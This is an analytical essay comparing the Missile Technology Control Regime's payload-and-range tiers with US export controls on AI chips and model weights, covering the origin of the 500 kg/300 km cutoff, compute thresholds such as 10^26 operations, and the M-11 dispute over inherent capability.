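# Missile export tiers as a template for AI chip and model-weight controls

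## The missile regime and the AI export controls set beside it

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), announced in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement under which member governments apply common rules to exports of missiles, drones and the parts and materials that go into them. Its best-known feature is a cutoff that puts any rocket or drone able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km in the stricter of two tiers. Members rarely approve exports of these systems. The cutoff has not changed since the regime began.

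Since October 2022 the United States has built up export controls on the chips that companies use to develop artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 it also published a rule covering finished AI models, but never enforced it. Like the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), these controls use numerical cutoffs, though they count computer operations instead of kilograms and kilometres. Officials have rewritten the AI cutoffs several times in four years, while the MTCR has kept its single cutoff for almost four decades.

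### Export licences and control lists

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods don't need one. Governments publish control lists of those that do, describing them by technical specifications such as a material's purity, an engine's thrust or a processor's speed. Many of the listed items, including AI chips, are "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military applications.

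In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the dual-use rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the act targets exports that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential. BIS's *What is an ECCN?* explains how exporters use the Commerce Control List. The exporter finds the entry that seems to describe the product and checks the product's specifications against each parameter in that entry. If the product fits, the entry's code and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. A product that fits no entry can usually be exported without one.

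An exception to that last rule is the catch-all control, under which an unlisted item may still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it, for instance if the exporter knows that it will go into a weapons programme. This control exists because nobody can list in advance everything a weapons programme might want to buy.

A licence requirement obliges the exporter only to apply for permission. Officials then decide according to a published review policy. This may be a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve, or case-by-case review, which means they weigh each application on its facts. Exporters who skip the application can face large penalties. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a settlement of about $252 million by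 Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, over machines it had re-exported from South Korea without a licence.

An export can take place without anything physical crossing a border. Emailing a design file to a foreign customer can count, and so can giving that customer access to software. Unlike a missile stage, an AI model can be exported without passing through a port. In a 2026 paper on AI and export controls, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI points out that intangible transfers like these are much harder for authorities to detect than shipments of goods, and that proving a violation may take digital forensics.

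### The Missile Technology Control Regime

*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a critical history from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the MTCR to a presidential directive of November 1982, in which the Reagan administration made it US policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The administration's worries included Soviet sales of Scud ballistic missiles across the Middle East and the parallel missile and nuclear programmes in Brazil, South Africa and Iraq. The United States opened talks with the other G7 members (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom). The seven agreed on the main terms by 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987. They based the 500 kg payload threshold on an estimate of what a crude nuclear warhead would weigh, and the 300 km range threshold on the shortest distance at which such a missile would be useful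 in a likely war.

Membership has since grown to 35 countries. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016; China is not a member. In 1992 the members widened the regime's purpose to cover the delivery of chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, and in 2003 they required one another to adopt catch-all controls.

According to its official account, the MTCR is not a treaty and is not legally binding. It has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. It has no provisions for verification or compliance, and it makes all decisions, including those on membership, by consensus. Members do not vote on individual exports. Each government handles its own licence applications under its own law. The closest the regime comes to mutual discipline is a "no-undercut" policy. CSIS describes this as a promise to refuse any export that another member has refused, but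 the regime's own wording is weaker and asks members only to consult before they consider such a sale.

The regime's rules are in two documents, the Guidelines and the Annex. The Guidelines, reprinted in the US government's handbook to the regime, MTCR (2017), set the common export policy in eight paragraphs. The Annex is the long, technical control list. Members write both into domestic law. The European Union, for example, copies the Annex into its own binding list, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the March 2024 edition as the source of that list's missile entries.

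The Annex sorts controlled items into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems, such as individual rocket stages and guidance sets, and the facilities for producing them. The standard example is the Scud, which according to CSIS was the only widely spread ballistic missile that met the payload and range thresholds in 1987. The Guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for every Category I item, whatever the buyer wants it for, and prohibit exports of Category I production facilities.

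Category II covers the remaining items, including complete missiles that reach 300 km but carry less than 500 kg. Many more of the items are parts, materials and machines with ordinary industrial uses. One entry in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers ball bearings of a specified precision grade with a bore between 12 and 50 mm. Governments review these exports case by case and may approve them, unless they judge that the item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

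A system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. An exporter therefore cannot move a controlled rocket stage into the looser tier by selling it as part of a larger system.

The regime's headline figures have stayed the same, but experts have kept editing the entries around them. Murphy (2019) reports that a revision agreed in Auckland changed the accuracy parameters for missile guidance systems, and the 2024 edition altered a single entry, on a high-strength steel. Governments have also changed how they interpret the text. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would treat some drones like fighter aircraft instead of like missiles, which removed the presumption of denial for those drones without changing either headline figure.

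### AI chips, training compute and model weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Many descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw images in video games, and Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known designer. Besides raw speed, a useful AI chip needs memory that can feed it data fast enough and connections that let thousands of chips work together as one machine. US rules have at various times targeted all three properties.

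The chips are used both to train AI models and to run them. An AI model is a program together with a huge set of numbers, its *model weights*, which determine the program's output for any input. At the start of training, the weights are useless. The chips run an example through the model, measure the error in the output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this across an enormous body of text or other data. SIPRI calls the resulting weights essentially the "knowledge" of the model. The computation used to run the finished model, when it answers questions or carries out tasks, is called *inference compute*.

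*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than 600 years to reach GPT-4's total. Ten thousand such chips, all running at full speed, would need a little over three weeks. The danger of exporting chips therefore depends on how many the buyer can gather as well as how good each one is, whereas quantity matters less for missiles.

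A trained model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model, and can also train it further for purposes its developer never intended. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Export law has long excluded published information. The MTCR Annex exempts technology "in the public domain", and SIPRI notes that other control lists generally do the same.

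One reason to control chips is to prevent harmful uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the design of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. A second reason is competition. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes an intention to keep the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's progress. The MTCR's founders had a narrower aim, and a cutoff is easier to justify when it serves one purpose than when it serves two that may conflict.

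The remaining, practical reason is that chips are the easiest input to an AI model to police. Basic algorithms circulate freely among researchers, and data can move over any network, but advanced chips are physical and countable, and they come from very few firms. Belfield observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

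### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Before 2022, the United States restricted chip sales to particular Chinese companies, notably the telecoms firm Huawei. Later controls applied to whole classes of chips.

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on exports to China of certain advanced chips and of equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS changed the way it measures chips, after Nvidia had designed versions for China that fell just below the first cutoff. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported the package as an effort to close loopholes. It took effect on 17 November.
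- 2024: BIS extended its China-wide controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued two rules. The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The other rule, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats as its companion, made chip factories look harder at their customers.
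- April and May 2025: The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved the H20 and a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD for sale in China, on terms that gave the US government a share of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own, then suspended the change within two months, during trade talks with China.
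- 15 January 2026: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issued guidance on companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, explains that the 2023 licence requirement still applies to them.
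- 19 November 2026: BIS added controls on chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies, required licences for five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion, and formally removed the Diffusion Rule from the books.

The latest of these documents use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as US agencies have done since September 2026 under an executive order. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, regardless of how capable the AI is.

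### What separates the two cases

Under the MTCR, an item's capability determines its tier. The Guidelines draw no distinction between members and outsiders, so an ally seeking a Category I rocket faces the same presumption of denial as any other country. American chip controls combine a performance cutoff with a list of destinations, so the same chip may ship freely to one country and be refused to another. The Diffusion Rule's three tiers classified countries rather than items.

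The MTCR also depended more on agreement among governments than the AI chip controls do. Seven supplier governments had to agree because any one of them could have sold what the others withheld. The United States has acted largely on its own over AI chips, although it negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment. It can act alone because it claims legal authority over some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology, even if they never enter the United States. Such controls are quicker to set up than a consensus among governments, but also quicker to undo, as the reversals of 2025 and 2026 suggest.

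The two regimes also differ in how reliably their units of measurement indicate capability. An operation is as well defined as a kilogram, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*. Missile controls have less of this problem because a warhead of a given weight still needs a rocket that can lift it. Even so, CSIS argues that precise guidance has made non-nuclear missiles a strategic threat in their own right, which a cutoff based on the weight of a nuclear warhead was never meant to capture.

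Writers on AI governance have paid the MTCR little attention. Those who mention it usually just list it among existing control regimes, and no one seems to have published a full mapping of its rules onto AI. Most look to nuclear institutions instead. Belfield, for example, proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those proposals depend on states accepting inspections or binding commitments. Existing AI export controls depend on neither, which already makes them more like the missile regime in that respect.

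## Deriving the cutoff from the danger

The MTCR's payload and range figures date to 3 June 1983, when a US Defense Department working group met to decide which missiles to keep from spreading. The Reagan administration had already defined the danger as missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. But a licensing official can't check a rocket against the words "nuclear-capable", so the group turned them into numbers. It tentatively proposed to control missiles that could carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km and typically land within 10 km of the target.

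Speier (1995), *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, is an insider's account. Speier joined the Defense Department in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office. CSIS reprints the passage about the numbers. In a foreword, Vann Van Diepen, who led the US government's work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, warns that the account reflects Speier's perspective, including a dislike of the State Department. That bias could affect what Speier says about who held up the talks, but probably not the figure for a warhead's weight.

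### A warhead and a map

For the payload, the group relied on Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. A staff member in the laboratory's non-proliferation group, the Z Division, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. A missile that can't lift the lightest likely bomb can't deliver any of the others, so governments can allow its export.

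This explains why the cutoff sits near the bottom of Livermore's range. A cutoff of 700 kg would have exempted missiles able to carry many of the bombs Livermore expected. The group didn't set the cutoff at the very bottom, presumably because it preferred a round number, so a missile below the cutoff could still have carried a 460 kg warhead.

Livermore's 500 kg estimate was a forecast of how light a nuclear warhead a newcomer would have the skill to build, and it could go out of date. Much lighter warheads were physically possible, since the United States had built some weighing well under 100 kg by the early 1960s.

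The group derived the range from a map of Korea, which it took to be the most compact theatre that nuclear-capable missiles might reach. A military planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km. Choosing the smallest theatre was cautious because a missile without the range needed in Korea would also fall short in the other likely theatres.

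Other accounts emphasize other regions. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, says that the distances referred mainly to the Middle East. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites a Canadian government release that refers to most of the theatres where a nuclear missile might be used. The accounts are compatible if the figure came from Korea but most of the concern was about the Middle East. Speier's account deserves the most trust on the origin of the figure because it is the one that describes the meeting itself. The Canadian release adds a more practical reason for the cutoff, that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure around which to build international controls.

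Bowen puts the range of the Scud-B, the Soviet missile Washington most wanted to stop, at only 280 km. It still counts as Category I because it carries a heavy warhead and would fly farther with a lighter one, and the regime's measuring rules account for that trade-off.

### How the accuracy test went missing

The 10 km figure is a circular error probable (CEP), a measure of missile accuracy equal to the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the shots land. The working group assumed a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, aimed at a spread-out city. It then asked how inaccurate the missile would have to be before the damage fell significantly, and arrived at about 10 km.

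A simple model shows why the answer is plausible. Suppose the city extends 10 km from the aim point in every direction and the shots scatter around that point in a bell curve. The share of shots that hit the city is then 1 − 2^(−(10/CEP)²), with the CEP in kilometres. This share is 94% for a CEP of 5 km, 50% for 10 km and 16% for 20 km.

By the time the seven governments announced the regime, the definition of a controlled missile no longer included accuracy. The White House (1987) still described the aim as limiting missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. But the fact sheet issued with the announcement, the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), refers to performance "in terms of payload and range" and leaves accuracy out.

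The figure remained in the list of subsystems. The June 1996 list attached to the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) places a guidance set in Category I if it can achieve an accuracy of 3.33% of the missile's range or better, such as a CEP of 10 km at 300 km. The MTCR Annex of 2024 has the same test. Ten divided by 300 is 3.33%, so this is almost certainly the working group's criterion applied to guidance sets.

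The fixed 10 km cutoff came from the size of a city, whereas the percentage that replaced it allows a larger error at longer range. A guidance set for a 1,500 km missile qualifies with a CEP of 50 km, and at that accuracy only about 3% of shots would hit the city in the model above. The percentage may still be a reasonable way to describe good guidance equipment, but the cutoff no longer has much to do with the damage a bomb would cause.

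The regime's documents don't explain why accuracy was removed from the missile definition, but the dispute over space rockets suggests a reason. A satellite launcher uses virtually the same technology as a ballistic missile, but it has no target on the ground and therefore no CEP. Bowen reports that the United States took about 18 months to persuade the other six governments that they had to control launchers too. An accuracy test would have given the reluctant governments grounds to exempt them.

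Poor accuracy was little reassurance. *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997) says that missiles of the Soviet SS-4 type were so inaccurate that they could be effective only with warheads of mass destruction. For such missiles, inaccuracy was more a sign of nuclear purpose than proof of harmlessness. A buyer can also improve the guidance after the sale, which is much easier than making a small rocket lift a heavier load.

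### Where the derivation stopped

A fighter jet can carry 500 kg over 300 km, but the regime has never covered piloted aircraft. Bowen recounts that an American official gave two reasons for leaving them out at the 1987 press conference. Missiles offered greater speed and surprise, and the official saw no feasible way to control the world aircraft market, which had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Commerce therefore helped decide which delivery systems would have a cutoff at all, even though the danger determined where the cutoff for missiles went. Drafters of AI controls face a harder version of this problem, because most buyers of AI chips are civilian companies.

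The known origin of the figures also shows where they no longer fit the danger. Ozga points out that chemical and biological warheads, which the members later brought within the regime's purpose, can go on small rockets far below both figures. The members could have repeated the 1983 exercise for these lighter warheads and lowered the cutoff. Instead, they kept it and added a rule that a government should presume denial for a missile of any size if it judges that the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. As Speier explained to the senators, the cutoff applies regardless of a missile's purpose, and the rule about intent applies regardless of its capability.

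### The origin of 10²⁶

The working group's method also works for technologies other than missiles. Its users name the harm, find the weakest system that could cause it, and describe that system in a unit an official can check before export. The method's main strength is that outsiders can dispute each step. If a new nuclear state learns to build a 300 kg bomb, everyone can see that a 500 kg cutoff is too high, because some missiles below the cutoff could carry that bomb.

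The best-known AI cutoff comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was a reporting duty, not an export control, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then BIS had used the same number in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

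The order did take the first step by defining the models of concern by the serious risks they could pose, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The number appears in a different part of the order, as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order does not connect the number to those risks. It has no counterpart to the Livermore estimate, such as a judgement of how much training a model needs before it can help a non-expert produce a pathogen.

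The cutoff reflects the state of the industry in 2023, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, among the most capable models available when Biden signed the order, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The cutoff was five times that, above the estimates for every model then on the market but within reach of the next generation. That was a sensible place to start for a reporting rule, because officials wanted early notice of systems that nobody had experience with.

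The order's second figure was more closely tied to a named harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the duty to report began at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the first figure. The drafters evidently thought a specialised model could be dangerous after much less training, but they gave no derivation for this figure either.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Two governments with overlapping worries therefore set thresholds a factor of ten apart. The thresholds trigger different duties, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the top of Livermore's estimate was only a little over twice the bottom, and a tenfold difference suggests that neither AI threshold is based on a measurement of the danger.

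When the Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule, it warned that powerful AI could help others develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyber operations and carry out mass surveillance. These dangers are reasons to control some models, but they don't explain why control should begin at 10²⁶ operations. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download a better one. That exemption tied the controls to the market, so as open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without becoming any safer.

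### The first chip cutoff

The chip cutoff of October 2022 followed the frontier even more closely. It applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation.

It looks very much as though officials based the cutoff on an existing product, Nvidia's A100 chip, which had been on sale since 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its predecessor, the V100, performs about 125 trillion operations per second and scores 2,000.

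BIS said that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights. But it didn't work out how much computing any of these harms requires, and trying to do so shows why the 1983 method is hard to repeat. American scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s with computers that performed thousands of operations per second. The minimum performance needed to design nuclear weapons is therefore far below that of any phone on sale today, and a cutoff at that level would be useless. The working group got a practical number because few countries could make even the weakest dangerous missile.

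Officials at the time offered a better justification for a cutoff at the frontier. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A cutoff meant to preserve a lead belongs near the best product on the market and should move whenever that product improves, so it makes little sense to defend the same number as the point where a weapons danger begins. Because keeping a lead and preventing a weapons danger call for different cutoffs, judging a proposed number requires knowing which aim it serves.

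### What goes in and what comes out

Unlike payload and range, which describe what a finished missile can do, training compute describes what went into making a model. A large amount of compute suggests a capable model, but a more efficiently trained model can be just as capable with less.

The missile regime does use some measures further up the chain. A rocket motor belongs to Category I if its total impulse, meaning its thrust added up over the time it burns, reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Annex doesn't explain the figure, but a rough calculation shows it is about the right size. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, an object needs a speed of about 1,700 metres per second to travel 300 km. A 500 kg payload moving at that speed has a momentum of roughly 0.86 million newton-seconds. The motor has to supply that much, plus enough to accelerate the rocket's structure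 and unburned fuel.

So a measurement made before the missile exists can work, provided that its relationship to the finished missile doesn't change. For rocket motors, that relationship is set by Newtonian mechanics and is the same now as in 1987.

Chips fall somewhere between the two cases. Operations per second fairly describe what a finished chip does, and in that respect TPP resembles payload. But the harm comes from the model trained or run on the chips, so the chip's output is only one input to that harm.

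The best defence of training compute as the basis for a cutoff is that no other quantity available before training both goes with capability and is difficult to conceal. For a standard language model, total compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data. A developer who plans a model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments therefore knows in advance that training will take about 10²⁶ operations, but cannot test what the model can do until it exists. Language models trained with more compute have, on the whole, predicted text better and handled a wider range of tasks. Training on this scale is difficult to conceal because it requires a large building and a great deal of electricity for a long time. It would take 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, about two months at full speed.

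However, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps changing, and it mostly falls. As algorithms become more efficient, a cutoff that catches the weakest dangerous model today will miss an equally dangerous one later. Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run, such as by letting it use more inference compute on each problem.

Livermore's forecast could also have become outdated if new nuclear states had learned to build lighter bombs. But building a lighter bomb takes years inside a secret weapons programme, while a better training method may reach every AI laboratory in a published paper. This objection rules out treating 10²⁶, or any other amount of compute, as a lasting boundary between safe and dangerous models, but officials can still use compute to decide which models to examine first.

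An AI cutoff derived in the manner of 1983 would have to start from a specific task, such as guiding a non-expert through the production of a pathogen. Researchers would use capability tests to find the weakest model that gave substantial help, then record how much compute its developer had used to train it. The result would probably be a range, like Livermore's 450 to 1,000 kg, and it would need a date. The drafters would then choose a figure near the bottom of the range. If that figure were 10²⁴ operations, they would still have to decide whether governments could administer a cutoff that caught so many ordinary commercial models. They might conclude that governments could not, as the MTCR's founders did about aircraft.

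## Measuring what a missile could do, not what its seller declares

A missile flies farther when it carries less, so a manufacturer can truthfully advertise the same missile with several combinations of payload and range. If officials compared only the advertised combination with the MTCR's cutoff, the manufacturer could keep a missile out of Category I by choosing which combination to advertise.

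The MTCR judges a missile by its *inherent capability*, the most it could do within its design, regardless of what the seller declares or the buyer intends. The members took 15 years to write down the details. During that time, the United States and China quarreled over the M-11, a Chinese missile with a declared range of 280 km.

### One missile, several ranges

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it can coast at most v²/g, where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A heavier payload lowers that speed, and because the speed is squared, the range shrinks by a larger percentage than the speed does.

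Take an invented missile that weighs 1,000 kg once its fuel has gone and flies 290 km with a 700 kg payload. Suppose also that its final speed is inversely proportional to its empty weight plus its payload. That is crude, since the engine has to push the unburned fuel as well, but it gives a curve of roughly the right shape:

range in km = 290 × (1,700 / (1,000 + payload in kg))²

| Payload | Range | Does this combination reach the cutoff? |
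|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 210 km | No, the range is too short |
| 700 kg | 290 km | No, the range is too short |
| 500 kg | 372 km | Yes |
| 300 kg | 496 km | No, the payload is too light |

The seller could honestly declare any of the four rows, and three of them look harmless, but the missile still belongs in Category I. Officials need only its range with a 500 kg payload to classify it, because a missile that falls short of 300 km with that load will also fall short with any heavier one.

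A clause in the introduction to the MTCR Annex tells governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. It applies to complete missiles and to parts that might go into them. The US government's MTCR handbook gives the example of a space rocket that its maker rates for satellites under 500 kg. The same rocket might be able to carry more than 500 kg over 300 km, which would put it in Category I. The clause contains no formula, so each government makes its own estimate.

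### The M-11 dispute

According to CSIS's *DF-11*, China began developing the M-11 in 1984 as one of a family of missiles for export, probably to compete with the Soviet Scud-B. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) gives its reported range as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. China argued that the MTCR did not cover the missile because this range was below the 300 km threshold. The United States replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 km with a lighter payload of 500 kg, so the two governments could agree on the published figures and still disagree about the missile's category.

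The published figures conflict. CSIS lists a range of 300 km with 500 kg, exactly on the cutoff. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes an export version that flies 120 to 295 km with 500 kg "or perhaps 800 kg". If 800 kg is right, the American reading is almost certainly right, because cutting the payload by 300 kg should add far more than 20 km of range. If the payload was only 500 kg, a range of 295 km would put the missile just outside Category I. The American case therefore depended on the payload at least as much as on the range that China kept citing.

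The M-11's category mattered even though the United States was at first penalising only the sale of parts. American law required sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly traded in Annex items contributing to a Category I missile in a country outside the regime. If the M-11 was not Category I, selling components for it to Pakistan did not trigger these sanctions.

Kan (2002) describes what followed in *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. In June 1991 the first Bush administration imposed sanctions over M-11 technology for Pakistan, and these sanctions cut off exports of supercomputers, satellites and missile technology to China. It waived them on 23 March 1992, after China had promised to abide by the MTCR. James Baker, then secretary of state, told reporters that Chinese officials had said the promise would cover the M-11. Wolfsthal thinks China knew how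 Washington interpreted the rule, whether or not Chinese officials had explicitly accepted that interpretation. On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration found that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions.

On 4 October 1994, US Secretary of State Warren Christopher and the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, settled how to measure a missile's capability. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg over 300 km, and the United States waived the sanctions on 1 November. Under the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the promise covered any missile that could generate enough energy for that flight, whatever combination of range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised. On paper, China's promise was stricter than the MTCR because it was an outright ban,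 whereas MTCR members accept only a strong presumption of denial.

Christopher described inherent capability more broadly at the signing. He said the regime also covered any missile that a user could modify to meet the cutoff, according to *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994). The State Department's version is based on the energy a missile already has, while Christopher's could extend to any missile that a competent engineer could improve, which makes its limit hard to define.

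The agreement also did not settle what China had already sold. Chinese officials never said that the M-11 was covered, and Wolfsthal reports that American officials privately worried about the omission. In 1998 a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre told senators that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. The CIA publicly confirmed in 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles, but the State Department answered that sanctions required a "high standard of evidence". One explanation for the delay, cited by Kan, is that the missiles had stayed in their crates at a Pakistani air base. In November 2000 the administration determined that Chinese entities had transferred Category I items, but waived the penalties in exchange for another Chinese promise.

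A clear measuring rule might have prevented the argument over 280 km, but probably not the sale of the M-11s. Wolfsthal suggests China may have sent them in response to the American sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

### The definitions of 2002

Members also measured missiles inconsistently, because until 2002 the Annex used the words "range" and "payload" without defining them. This caused the most trouble with cruise missiles, which fly under power for the whole journey and burn fuel at a rate that depends on their speed and altitude. In the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002), Speier explains that some members calculated range at unfavourable altitudes and used the shorter range this gave to argue that they could export the missile.

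The members agreed on definitions at a meeting in Warsaw in September 2002. In the current MTCR Annex, range is the maximum distance that a system can travel in stable flight, measured over the surface of the Earth. Technical notes fix the conditions:

- The system has a full load of fuel, and officials consider the maximum that its design allows.
- Operational restrictions don't count, and neither do outside constraints such as the reach of a data link.
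- A rocket follows whatever trajectory takes it farthest.
- A drone or cruise missile flies one way, at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude.
- The air is a standard atmosphere with no wind.

The range calculated under these conditions can be well above anything the operator expects to see. A reconnaissance drone normally has to fly home, so it can work no farther away than half the distance its fuel allows, and its radio link may limit it further. The Annex still counts the full one-way distance, because a drone used as a weapon would not need to return.

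Payload is the total mass that a system can carry or deliver, excluding mass used to keep it in flight. The Annex lists what counts as payload for each type of vehicle, which for a drone includes cameras and recovery parachutes. Many of the items count if they can be removed without damaging the vehicle's structural integrity, so a seller can't understate the payload by describing a removable bracket as part of the airframe.

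Some ballistic missiles release a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The Annex counts that shell as payload, so if such a missile has a 500 kg payload, its warhead must weigh less than 500 kg. How officials measure payload therefore affects which warheads the 500 kg cutoff covers.

The March 2024 edition of the Annex appears to be the newest. The EU updated its own control list in September 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) attributes that update to decisions by three other export control regimes.

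The definitions fix the conditions of the calculation but still leave a good deal to judgement. The manufacturer usually has the best design data, so a foreign government may have to work from photographs, test flights and intelligence. No MTCR body settles the matter if two governments reach different answers.

### A defensive missile under the same rule

Inherent capability is measured without regard to purpose, so it can also count against missiles that nobody means to fire at the ground. In August 1999 the United States and Japan agreed to develop parts of a ship-launched interceptor together. It would carry a small device above the atmosphere to collide with an incoming missile. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control researcher, calculated in *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2000) that the interceptor, used as a surface-to-surface missile, would have a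 range of about 2,500 km with its own light payload and 261 km with 500 kg.

Li's figures fit the simple curve quite well. The heavier load cuts the speed at burnout to a little under a third, from 4.5 to 1.42 km per second. If range is proportional to the square of speed, it should fall to about a tenth, which is what Li found with a fuller model.

At 261 km, the interceptor is below the Category I cutoff. Li argued that it might still belong in Category I because the model was uncertain and a simple engine upgrade might be possible. The argument from uncertainty is fair, since Li had to guess some of the interceptor's specifications and the result was within 15% of the cutoff. The upgrade argument depends on what "inherent capability" means. Christopher's broad 1994 wording would have supported Li, and so would have counted against an American project. The current definition refers to the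 design characteristics of the system under review, which makes it harder to count an engine the system doesn't have.

Li also considered whether a 500 kg nuclear warhead would fit on such a slim rocket. The warhead would be wider than the rocket and make its flight less stable, but Li thought the missile could still reach its range. The Annex defines payload by mass alone, so a poor fit does not change how the missile is classified, though it does affect how dangerous the missile would be.

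The interceptor much more clearly belongs in Category II, because it can fly far beyond 300 km with a light payload. Li thought governments should refuse the transfer even as a Category II item, since they could not verify how the other side later used the knowledge. The United States was then urging China to adopt the MTCR's rules in full, and Li warned that this project would make the rules look like they constrained China without making it more secure. A government that insists on judging missiles by their maximum capability has to expect others to judge its own exports the same way.

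### Item 19 and lighter payloads

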